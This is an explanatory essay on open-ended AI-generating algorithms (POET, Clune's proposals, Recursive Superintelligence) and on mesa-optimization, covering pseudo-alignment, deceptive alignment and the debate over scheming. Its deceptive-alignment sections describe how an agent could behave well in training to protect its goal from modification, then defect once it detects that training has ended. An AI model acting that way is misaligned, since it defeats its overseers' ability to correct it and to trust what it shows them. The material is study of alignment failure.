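Training directly on POET's hard courses also failed. On three of them, the best scores from five attempts each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while success required 230. The agents walked up to the first big obstacle and stopped, because standing still avoided the penalty for falling. A stuck search explains this more simply than a misplaced goal of staying upright. Small changes to the agent's weights made it fall, and none got it past the obstacle.

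Wang and colleagues then trained agents on a series of courses that became steadily harder until they matched one of POET's, using as much computation as POET had. This often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but not for the other two. The comparison favours POET, however, because all the target courses were ones it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to any particular course chosen in advance.

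The transfers make it harder to know what selection has shaped an agent to do. The walker on flat ground stands upright because its ancestor had to clear stumps, but an observer couldn't learn that from its present course. As old courses are removed from the list, an agent may keep habits from environments that no longer exist. Inferring its inner objective would require knowing the full history of courses that shaped it.

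POET is far from a full AI-GA. People chose the network's architecture and the learning algorithm, and the program could adjust only a few numbers that described the terrain. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, notes that the original still did not balance creativity with optimisation well. In a later lecture, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Clune lists the small, hand-chosen range of environments as POET's drawback and presents a successor, OMNI-EPIC, as a remedy. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model proposes tasks meant to be new and interesting, then writes the code for the environment and its reward.

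The change affects goals as well as variety. POET's walkers all learned from the same reward formula, so a new course only changed what they had to do to earn reward. If the outer loop also generates the reward formula, it can change what agents learn to pursue. Singh and colleagues' searches also varied the reward, but they evaluated every candidate with a fixed fitness function. An open-ended search may have only a rule about which tasks are learnable and interesting, and that rule specifies very little about what the resulting agents should value.

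### What Clune thought could go wrong

Clune's 2019 paper discusses the dangers of its own proposal. Clune's largest concern specific to AI-GAs is that they are, by definition, attempts to create a runaway process that produces intelligence superior to ours. Progress might also be sudden. Researchers could have the necessary computing power for some time without much happening, until somebody adds the last missing ingredient, perhaps without realising it until afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs, but did not rule out a large jump without them.

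Clune also expects the values of AI produced by an AI-GA to be harder to control than those of AI that people build piece by piece. A researcher might imitate nature by making agents compete to survive, and the winners could be violent, jealous or deceptive because those traits helped them survive. If people believed, rightly or wrongly, that this kind of competition was the fastest route to general AI, somebody would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

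This danger can arise even when an agent's objective matches the outer criterion. If the outer loop selects for survival, and deceiving rivals helps an agent survive, the loop also selects for deception. The fault lies in the criterion and the world the designers set up. Making agents pursue the criterion more faithfully would not help, and might make things worse.

An AI-GA would probably also produce a large system that nobody understands. The manual path might produce one that is easier to understand, since people who assemble a system from parts know more about what each part is for. But Clune notes that even the small networks of 2019 were very hard to interpret, so large systems might be too opaque on either path for the difference to matter.

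Clune also asks whether it would be right to run an AI-generating algorithm, since the agents it produces might suffer. Evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence, and he thinks sufficiently complex artificial agents could also come to feel pain. If so, a search through vast numbers of them might repeat that suffering.

Clune gives three reasons for publishing anyway. New technologies do more good than harm on balance, although this one could be an exception. Society can prepare better if it knows about the path and its risks. And if the path is the fastest, Clune finds it hard to imagine people not taking it. Clune had discussed the decision at length with people who disagreed, and wrote that it was not an easy one.

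The second reason is a better argument for describing the path than for promoting it. Clune does both, asking the field to shift a substantial share of its research towards AI-GAs. That shift could bring the risks sooner as well as the benefits. But he also calls for safety research specific to AI-GAs and says that the people who build them should ideally do some of it.

### When a gap between goals may be welcome

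A year later, in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) looked more closely at where goals can diverge in an open-ended search. They distinguished three levels, partly by adapting Hubinger and colleagues' account. Their main example was evolution, which they treated, for the sake of argument, as if a designer had started it to produce beneficial general intelligence.

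| Level | Meaning | In the example of evolution | Nearest term used so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer really wants, including safety | Beneficial general intelligence | None; it lies outside both loops |
| Explicit incentives | The pressure that actually drives the search | Survival and reproduction | Outer criterion |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents in effect optimise | Hunger, sexual desire and other human motives | Learning signal and inner objective together |

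The two-loop formula leaves out the top level, where an outer criterion can itself be a poor version of what its designer wanted. The bottom level groups the learning signal and the agent together. Hunger, for example, can be both a signal that trains a person to find food and part of what the person wants. But the forager that learned to chase red things shows why separating the two is sometimes useful.

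In ordinary machine learning, the top two levels are usually close. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more of a guess about what might lead to the desired result. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't specify the products. They think this makes open-ended search harder to control, although they cite the breeding of tame foxes as a sign that people can later reshape what such a search produces.

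Evolution does not explicitly reward being intelligent or beneficial. Human motives also differ from what evolution rewards, because they are proxies that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues observe that obesity and drug addiction kill more people in rich countries than starvation does, so a proxy such as hunger can now do harm. But they argue that this difference between human motives and evolution's incentive also produced much of what people value.

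Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the ability to reason evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce. People could then use it to ask where their desires came from and decide that other things mattered more. They came to care about justice, love, creativity and understanding for their own sake. A society that maximised reproduction above all else would cut most of this as waste. They conclude that "nearly everything of moral worth" comes from humans going beyond what evolution selected for. If they are right, a designer might sometimes want agents to go beyond what they were selected for too.

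How convincing this argument is depends on the standard we use. Birth control is a plain failure of the search if the standard is reproduction, but it may be part of a success if the standard is beneficial intelligence, because reproduction was a bad proxy for that aim. So when the search criterion is bad, it can be good for agents to diverge from it. But this helps only if they move closer to the ideal objective as they diverge, and the argument doesn't guarantee that. Humans are also judging their own case. We would expect them to approve of the aims they ended up with, and creatures with quite different aims might approve of theirs.

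Ecoffet and colleagues accept that there is fairly strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable agent can have almost any goal, however trivial. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that turns everything into paperclips even though it can understand how pointless this is. Other products of search may therefore lack the human ability to question inherited desires. Ecoffet and colleagues add that agents might be more likely to reach our moral conclusions if ethical truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, but philosophers disagree about whether they do.

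### From proposal to company

Clune is now one of the eight founders of Recursive Superintelligence, whose launch was covered in The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). The company announced its plans on 13 May 2026. By then it had raised over $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion and had fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). In July it agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon Web Services, according to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026).

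The company's argument closely resembles the 2019 paper's. Recursive's home page cites evolution as the process that created human intelligence, and the trend of learned methods replacing hand-designed ones. According to their announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the founders expect the fastest path to superintelligence to be AI that "recursively improves itself" through open-ended algorithms. They plan to start with AI that improves AI and then extend the method to other sciences.

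In 2019 Clune described an AI-GA as an algorithm that bootstraps itself from scratch, although the paper also suggested letting it learn from the internet. The later lecture instead makes human data central, because a system that has already learned from human text and video can skip much of the search and doesn't need "a planet-sized computer". Clune's recent work also includes *HyperAgents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which describes agents that learn to improve their own learning processes.

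In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, published after the company's founding, Clune writes of having lost sleep over the question for years and again gives three reasons for doing this work. The first is that superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and help protect the environment, benefits that Clune believes outweigh the risks. The second is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. The third is that open-ended algorithms can make AI safer by searching for surprising abilities and failures in existing models, which developers can then fix.

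Clune's claim of inevitability has become stronger since 2019. At that time, he expected people to take the AI-GA path if it proved to be the fastest. He now believes that self-improving AI is coming either way. Even if that is true, a well-funded company can still affect how soon it arrives and how careful its builders are.

The third reason is new and addresses part of the earlier worry about inspection. A search that generates its own tests could produce a field of red pebbles and expose a forager that chases red things. It would help less if nobody could say which behaviour counts as a failure, or if the agent went wrong only in situations the search never produced. Clune promises that the company will put safety and alignment first and expand that work as its systems become more powerful, but he does not explain how it would control the values of what an open-ended search creates.

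## The 2019 argument that search can produce optimizers with their own goals

Clune expected the values of an AI-GA's products to be hard to control, because a competitive search might reward the wrong traits. In June 2019, a month after his paper, Hubinger and colleagues described a problem that remains even if the outer criterion is good. A search for high-scoring algorithms may find an algorithm that itself runs a search, and nothing guarantees that the inner search has the same objective as the outer one. They examined when this would happen and what objective the inner search would then have.

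### What counts as an optimizer

In the paper, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and rates the resulting positions is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers resemble the bottle cap, since training has optimized them to make few errors but they generally don't optimize anything themselves.

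The definition depends on which algorithm a system runs, so one system may count as an optimizer while another that behaves identically does not. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the paper used a very mechanistic definition. A looser alternative is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which lets us treat anything as having a goal if that is the best way to predict what it does.

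The paper calls the process that searches over algorithms the base optimizer, and it calls the outer criterion the base objective. If the resulting algorithm is itself an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is different from the behavioural objective, which is what an observer would infer from watching everything the algorithm does. A bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but it has no mesa-objective.

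A trained network is a mesa-optimizer if its computation amounts to a search. The term refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues also split the problem of getting a system to do what people want into two parts. Outer alignment means the base objective matches what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means the mesa-objective matches the base objective. Clune's deceptive survivors would be a failure of outer alignment, because deception helped them meet the criterion.

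### Looking for a learner and finding one by accident

The paper uses "mesa" to mean below, as the opposite of "meta", which is Greek for above. In meta-optimization, the task is to produce a good optimizer, such as a better version of gradient descent. Mesa-optimization can arise on any task, when the solution itself performs optimization because this helps with the task.

An AI-GA could contain both meta-optimization and mesa-optimization. When its outer loop searches for a learning rule, that is meta-optimization, because a learning rule is an optimizer and the designers intended to produce one. The learning rule then trains an agent to do well at some task, such as finding food. If the agent gets better at this by comparing possible routes, it may be a mesa-optimizer, which the designers did not intend. There would then be three nested searches, for a learning rule, for the agent's weights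 and for a route. Goals could diverge between the first and second searches, as with the forager with a sweet tooth, or between the second and third, as with the forager that chased red things.

RL² is harder to classify, because its designers wanted a learner but rewarded only success at the tasks. Hubinger and colleagues considered this kind of work the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. It is less clear whether such networks meet the paper's own definition. A network that keeps a tally on a two-armed bandit is learning but hardly searching. A network that works out where each choice would lead, as the one trained on the two-stage task seemed to, is a better candidate, though its behaviour alone cannot show whether it meets the definition.

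### When inner search is worth its cost

Some tasks do not need an inner search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a base optimizer can find those rules. Chess has too many positions for simple rules to be enough, and the best chess programs of 2019 used search that people had programmed in. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network without built-in search would have to learn something similar to play well.

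They explain the difference with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Ten bits therefore single out one policy in 1,024. The base optimizer has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend them in two ways. It can tune ready-made responses, but it has to divide this effort among all $N$ situations. Or it can build an inner search that supplies $x$ bits in whichever situation the agent meets. Building the search costs $f(x)$ bits. The best size for the inner search is

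$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad f(x)\le P$$

Adding one bit of inner search takes about $f'(x)$ bits away from tuning, so each situation loses only $f'(x)/N$ bits of tuning and gains a whole bit of search. The base optimizer should therefore enlarge the inner search until $f'(x)=N$, or until it runs out of bits.

Suppose that $P=1000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, so that each further bit of inner search takes more optimization to produce than the one before. The best amount of inner search is then $x^{*}=N/2$ bits, and each situation receives a total of $P/N+N/4$ bits, as long as the base optimizer has enough optimization power to produce that much inner search.

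| Situations ($N$) | Best inner search ($x^{*}$) | Cost of building it | Total bits per situation | Total without inner search |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 10 |

Inner search adds only 2.5 per cent to the total with 10 situations, but more than triples it with 100. With 100, the rule would call for 50 bits of inner search. That would require 2,500 bits from the base optimizer, more than it has, so it puts everything into the search and tunes nothing.

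Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. Real tasks overlap, and what a network learns from one often helps with others. If tuning carried over perfectly, $N$ would effectively be 1, and the best inner search would supply half a bit. It is also unclear how to count situations, since two mazes may differ in every turn and still need the same general approach.

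The model also assumes that the resources an inner search requires do not depend on $N$. The paper's justification is that a search algorithm is much the same wherever it runs, which is plausible for similar environments but only approximately true. The model adds bits from tuning to bits from search, although good tuning may reduce how much the search can add. It also sets no limit on how much the agent can compute before acting, though the paper acknowledges that there must be one.

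The model also assumes that the base optimizer finds the best value of $x$. But gradient descent and most evolutionary methods move by small improvements, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. Suppose that adding any inner search, however weak, uses up 300 bits, so that $f(x)=300+x^2$ whenever $x>0$. With 10 situations, the best design that includes a search now gives 72.5 bits per situation, well below the 100 from tuning alone. With 50 situations, including a search is still better, at 26.5 bits against 20, but the first small step towards it lowers the total from 20 to about 14. A base optimizer that accepts only improvements would never take that step, a problem the paper calls reachability.

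Even if all the assumptions held, the model would show only that adapting on the spot is advantageous. An agent can adapt by learning, as the bandit player does, or by combining habits, without searching for outputs that score well on an objective.

A separate argument is based on simplicity. A list of every turn in one very long maze is longer than a short program that can solve any maze. A base optimizer that favours short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it trained on only one maze. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions, but that doesn't mean they favour the shortest program. Hubinger and colleagues say it is less clear how far realistic training methods select for mesa-optimizers.

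### What an AI-generating algorithm adds

An AI-GA has several of the features that should favour inner search. Clune's third pillar is meant to keep producing new environments, which would make the relevant $N$ large if each agent had to handle many of them. POET generates many courses, but each walker trains on one at a time, so its own $N$ stays small apart from the courses its ancestors encountered. A system that required every agent to handle all the courses would create much more pressure towards inner search.

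Memory should also help, because a search has to store what it has tried, and a recurrent network can spread its calculation over several time steps by carrying intermediate results forward. The 2019 paper called networks that also carry this state from one episode to another "completely hypothetical", although RL² already kept its memory across the episodes of one lifetime.

Hubinger and colleagues call the third feature an information funnel. Gradient descent sets each connection in a network directly, so it can store a separate response for each situation if the network is large enough. Evolution can change a brain only through DNA, which has to describe the brain in compressed form. This funnel favours general procedures, such as search, over stored responses.

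The paper suggests that a system that learns to design architectures may have a similar funnel, because it needs one design policy that works for every problem. Clune's first two pillars fit this description. If the outer loop controls only a hundred numbers in a learning rule while the agent has a million weights, those numbers can't store the answers, so the outer loop has to find a rule that lets agents learn them. But this mainly favours good learning. The agent's own weights come from the inner loop, which may set them directly, so the funnel doesn't show that the finished agent will search.

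Other design choices make mesa-optimization less likely. Limits on computing time favour ready-made responses over search, and building a search into the system reduces the benefit of the network learning its own. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, and described the conditions for it as "very poorly understood".

### Why the objectives may differ

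If the base optimizer does find a mesa-optimizer, it has selected that algorithm for what it does. The paper puts this in two lines:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy of the network with parameters $\theta$. In the first line, the base optimizer chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. In the second, the network chooses the policy that scores best on its mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. This assumes the network finds the best policy, which real networks won't always do. The mesa-objective affects the base score only through the policy, so any mesa-objective that leads to the right behaviour in training scores equally well on the base objective.

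The paper's example resembles the forager that chased red things. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, an agent that learned to pursue red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors. The paper uses "pseudo-alignment" for agreement between the agent's objective and the base objective that holds only on the training data, and "robust alignment" for agreement that also holds in new environments.

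Hubinger and colleagues call the underlying problem unidentifiability, meaning that more than one objective fits the training data. The number of such objectives can grow quickly. Suppose that all doors in the training mazes are red, tall and set into an outer wall, and that nothing else in the mazes has any of these features. An agent could pursue things with any one of these features, any two, or all three, so seven objectives would match "reach a door" perfectly in training. With ten such features, there would be 1,023.

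Sometimes the data show what the reward depends on, but selection still fails to use that information. In another example from the paper, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button and one that wants the lamp on both press the button as often as they can, so they receive the same score.

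Some rival objectives also have an advantage over the intended one, because a proxy can save the agent computation. A child that tries to avoid pain doesn't have to work out how a stubbed toe might affect its chances of having descendants twenty years later, as it would if having descendants were its only goal. The thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues' search discovered gave their agents a similar shortcut. When the base optimizer selects a good proxy, it does some of the agent's reasoning in advance, which leaves the agent more time to find better plans. The relationship between the proxy and the base objective only has to be stable enough during training.

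A proxy may also be simpler to represent than the base objective. If we write objectives as strings of bits, a base objective 20 bits long has about a million shorter alternatives, and a more complicated one has even more. Most of these will not fit the training data, but some may. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the related point that human values involve many edge cases and fine moral distinctions, so a shortcut that complies with the instructions on most training inputs can take fewer effective parameters than the objective behind them.

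Gradual training may favour proxies too. To pursue the base objective through a proxy, an agent has to know both how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects the base objective. The second is of little use without the first. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect that a network will often become good at pursuing proxies first and may or may not become robustly aligned later.

### Kinds of pseudo-alignment

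The paper illustrates most kinds of pseudo-alignment with cleaning robots that do their job well in training.

| Kind | What the robot pursues | Why it cleans in training | What makes it stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | Sweeping dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | It discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again |
| Instrumental alignment | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | It finds the soil in a potted plant |
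| Suboptimality alignment | Less stuff in existence | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt | It learns that the dirt still exists |

The first two are forms of proxy alignment that differ in the direction of cause and effect. The sweeping robot cleans the floor as a side effect of achieving its own goal, while the dust collector cleans the floor in order to achieve its goal. In the general case, the agent pursues something that increases both objectives.

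Better reasoning alone can make the third robot fail, even if its surroundings don't change. Good behaviour by a weak system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one with the same objective will behave. The paper also describes approximate alignment, in which the network is too small to represent the base objective exactly. A larger network should reduce this error, but it could also make a mesa-optimizer more likely to arise.

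### Deceptive alignment

With enough varied training, proxies such as redness stop working, and the network has to represent the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can happen in two ways. Training may change the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. Or the network may learn about the base objective as a fact about its situation and keep its own goal. It might then behave well because it expects that training would otherwise change that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, an extreme form of instrumental alignment, because the network pursues the base objective only as a means to its own.

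The paper's example uses a three-by-three grid, with the agent starting at the bottom left. The base objective is to reach corner A at the top left, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B at the top right as many times as possible. The agent is trained during the first two of five episodes, and if it goes to B in either of them, training replaces its goal with the base objective. After training, its parameters stay fixed.

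An agent that goes to B in the first episode visits it only once, because it goes to A from then on. If it instead goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can visit B in the remaining three episodes. Three visits are better than one, so an agent that knows the rules behaves perfectly throughout training.

The paper gives three conditions for deceptive alignment, and we can see what each one does by removing it from the example:

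1. The agent's objective has to extend beyond changes to its parameters. An agent that cared only about the current episode would go straight to B.
2. The agent has to know that training selects it by some criterion, and roughly what that criterion is. Otherwise it would also go straight to B, expecting five visits.
3. The agent has to expect the threat of modification to end. If all five episodes were training, an agent that kept pretending would never reach B.

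An advanced system could meet the second condition by learning about its training from ordinary data. The paper's example is an agent that reads about current AI to forecast technology stocks. The third condition concerns what the agent expects, so an agent that wrongly believed training was about to end might also behave deceptively.

The origin of the first condition is the least clear. RL² trains a network on its total reward over several episodes, but the weights change only between lifetimes, so this alone doesn't create a goal that extends across weight changes. MAML comes closer because its outer loop scores an agent after the inner loop has updated it, so it can favour behaviour that helps only after an update. But this is still much weaker than having a goal about the distant future and protecting it from training.

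The result also depends heavily on the agent recognising when training ends. Suppose it cannot tell which episode it is in and can only choose a fixed probability of going to B. Under the rules above, the best probability is 5/9, which gives about 1.13 visits on average. Hubinger and colleagues give a slightly higher probability, 0.61. Either probability gives the agent little more than the single visit it would get by going to B at once. At 5/9, it would also reveal its goal during training about 80 per cent of the time.

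Hiding the difference is hard in practice, however. People usually want a system to do new things after training, and new tasks are a sign that training is over. An agent could also wait for something that nobody can fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor during training.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that once an agent is fully deceptive, its goal may "crystallize". The goal no longer affects how the agent behaves in training, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Carlsmith (2023) argues in *Scheming AIs* that the goal may instead drift, because training doesn't hold in place a goal that makes no difference to the score. Training also keeps adjusting the network to perform better, which could change the agent's goals if they are closely linked to its skills. An agent that foresaw these changes would gain less from pretending.

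### What the number of possible goals can tell us

Much of the case for expecting pseudo-alignment, and deception in particular, is a counting argument. Only one objective is exactly right, while many others fit the training data. Deception adds many more, because if agents that want paperclips and agents that want staples would both behave well until training ends, then almost any long-term goal is compatible with a perfect training score.

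Carlsmith calls it "scheming" when an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes a strict counting argument from a hazy one. The strict argument is that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber the alternatives. The hazy argument is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless we know of something in training that prevents it. He relies on the hazy version, which he admits is "not especially principled". He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods and long real-world tasks to train an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation.

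Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers by training on 992 of the about 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gives wrong answers elsewhere, so counting functions would predict that the network fails on new problems, but such networks do well on them. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and these bad solutions were often near the good ones in parameter space.

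The parody works against a count of functions, but training selects parameters, and many settings of the parameters can produce the same function. Suppose a tiny network has 20 on-off settings. A general rule for addition needs 6 of them, and the other 14 can take any values, so 16,384 networks implement the rule. Memorising the training problems takes 16 settings, and the remaining 4 determine the answers to new problems, so there are 16 memorising networks, each with a different function. The memorising functions therefore outnumber the rule 16 to 1, but the networks that implement the rule outnumber the memorising networks by about 1,000 to 1.

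Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin" in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. A simple specification leaves more settings free, so there are more ways to implement it. On this view, a proper count predicts that networks will generalise, but it can still predict schemers, because a schemer's goal can be whatever the free settings happen to contain, while an honest agent has to specify the right goal.

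In the tiny network, this reply depends on whether the right goal takes more settings than the reasoning from an arbitrary long-term goal to good behaviour. Suppose the goal takes $g$ settings and the reasoning takes $r$, not counting settings that both kinds of agent need. There are then $2^{g-r}$ schemers for every honest agent. If the goal takes 12 settings and the reasoning takes 8, there are 16 times as many schemers as honest agents, and swapping the two numbers reverses the ratio.

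Carlsmith argues that $g$ is probably small. Any capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand its situation, so an honest agent only has to point to the right concept. Picking one concept out of $2^{50}$ takes at most about 50 bits. He thinks of simplicity mainly as a way to free up parameters that can improve performance, and 50 parameters out of a trillion would make almost no difference. The 50 bits would matter enormously in a pure count of networks, because each bit halves the number.

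He compares this with the time a schemer loses. If a network can take up to 10,000 sequential steps and needs ten to decide to play along, it loses 0.1 per cent of its thinking time. By a cautious estimate, a simpler goal saves about 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. These figures are rough, and a model with a good memory would not need to repeat the decision each time. Byrnes argues that $r$ may be small too, because asking about a powerful AI already assumes that training gave it the ability to make long-term plans and to deceive.

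Counting cannot decide between these views, because the result depends on how we describe the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with a geometry puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random straight line across the circle. The chance that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the process that picks the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. The post still gives counts some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train a system.

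A critic commented that under almost any reasonable way of describing AI goals, only a tiny share are friendly. The post's author answered that evolution produces legs quite easily, even though most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would produce none. The comparison shows that strong selection can produce very rare outcomes. It doesn't show that training selects for the right goal, because legs affect an animal's success, while the content of a schemer's goal doesn't affect its score.

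The remaining question is about how training works, and estimates differ widely. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1 per cent or less. One of their reasons is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a chance to escape. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rates the route to deceptive alignment as very unlikely to plausible, depending on which solutions training favours and how people use the system.

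### Whether the wrong goal requires an inner search

The paper's definition of an optimizer has attracted criticism from two sides. Matthew Barnett argues in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* that a network can pursue the wrong goal without any inner search. His example is an agent that learns to go to the nearest key because keys usually lead to reward. The agent might simply follow walls until it sees a key, then walk towards the key. It wouldn't meet the paper's definition of an optimizer, but it would behave as if it wanted keys. Barnett prefers the term "malign generalization", which he credits to Hjalmar Wijk, for cases where a trained system does something in use that is so bad that we would rather it had failed completely.

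Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, largely accepted this. He was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it. The second claim requires only some meaningful way to talk about goals, and he regretted that the paper had tied it so closely to inner search.

The definition affects what researchers should look for. If dangerous systems have an explicit objective in their weights, a tool that reads it out could reveal the problem, but it would find nothing in the key-seeking network. Another reply to Barnett's post defends the narrower idea with a comparison to prisoners. A prisoner who plans an escape for an hour a day is nearly as hard to hold as one who thinks of nothing else. Likewise, a system could be dangerous even if it searched only part of the time.

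Belrose and Pope object that a system can run an inner search without adopting the search's objective as its own goal. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a second program picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. This is an explicit search with an explicit objective. If the system compared more and more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the second program, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. That would be a bad result, but the system would probably not start scheming to avoid lawsuits, for example by blackmailing the hospital's managers.

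Hubinger and colleagues had allowed for both objections. In a footnote, they write that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. In their conclusion, they describe the work as "still only speculative" and acknowledge that mesa-optimizers might turn out to be very unlikely, in which case inner alignment would not be a concern.

The LessWrong post *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* makes a more technical criticism. It argues that a mesa-objective can never strictly match a base objective, so robust alignment as the 2019 paper defines it is impossible. Under the paper's definitions, the base objective ranks whole algorithms, while the mesa-objective ranks the possible outputs of one algorithm. The post says that this has little consequence for solving the problem. We can still ask whether the agent's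 choices keep scoring well in new environments, as in the red-door example.

Barnett also doubts that the definition fits humans, the paper's best-known example of mesa-optimizers. He argues that people usually compare only three or four options before they act, after rules of thumb have eliminated most of the others. He sees little reason to believe that the brain ranks the remaining options by an explicit objective.

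## What human evolution shows about nested search, debated from 2019 to 2026

Barnett doubts that people choose between options by explicit inner search, but the argument from human evolution doesn't depend on that. It requires only that selection favoured our ancestors by one standard and that we now pursue something else, as people who use contraception seem to do.

### The analogy, term by term

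Biologists call the standard inclusive genetic fitness. It counts an organism's own offspring, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, discounted by how distantly they are related:

$$W=n+\sum_i r_i\,b_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of offspring the organism has unaided, $b_i$ is the number of extra offspring that relative $i$ has because of the organism's help, and $r_i$ is the relatedness between the two, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. If a woman raises two children unaided and helps her sister raise two more than the sister otherwise would, the woman's score is $2+\tfrac12\times2=3$.

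Genes became more common if they tended to raise this number in their carriers. This process produced a brain that learns and finds food, status and sex rewarding.

| Two-loop formula | Human evolution |
|---|---|
| Outer loop | Natural selection among genes |
| Outer criterion | Inclusive genetic fitness |
| Inner loop | Learning in one brain over one life |
| Learning signal | Innate drives, such as pain or pleasure in sweet food |
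| Inner objective | What a particular adult wants |

Most versions of the analogy treat the last two rows as one. Contraception, like the forager's sweetener, belongs to the criterion–signal gap, because sex remains rewarding but no longer leads to children. Other cases belong to the signal–agent gap. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) mentions people who dislike their own hunger and work against that signal by taking Ozempic to weaken it.

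### From "daemons" to the "sharp left turn"

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, asked why humans evolved any motive except fitness, given that their brains can work out how their actions affect their number of descendants. Part of the answer is that no one had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago, long after human drives had evolved.

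Writers on AI safety called optimizers that arise unplanned inside a search "optimization daemons". Hubinger and colleagues replaced that term with "mesa-optimizers" in 2019. They used humans as an example, but called the comparison only "an evocative analogy".

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put much more weight on the example of human evolution in 2022, in essays that Byrnes quotes at length. Soares predicted that an AI would at some point start to generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its good behaviour would not generalise along with its abilities. He called this the sharp left turn. His precedent is that apes ate and mated because they were hungry or because it felt good, and when their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of starting to eat and mate for the sake of fitness.

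The prediction is that an AI's abilities will jump and that its goals will turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky connects these claims by arguing that feedback from the world corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals. False beliefs cause prediction errors, which training reduces. But training doesn't correct a wrong goal if the agent pursuing it does well, so more learning can make the agent more capable without changing what it wants.

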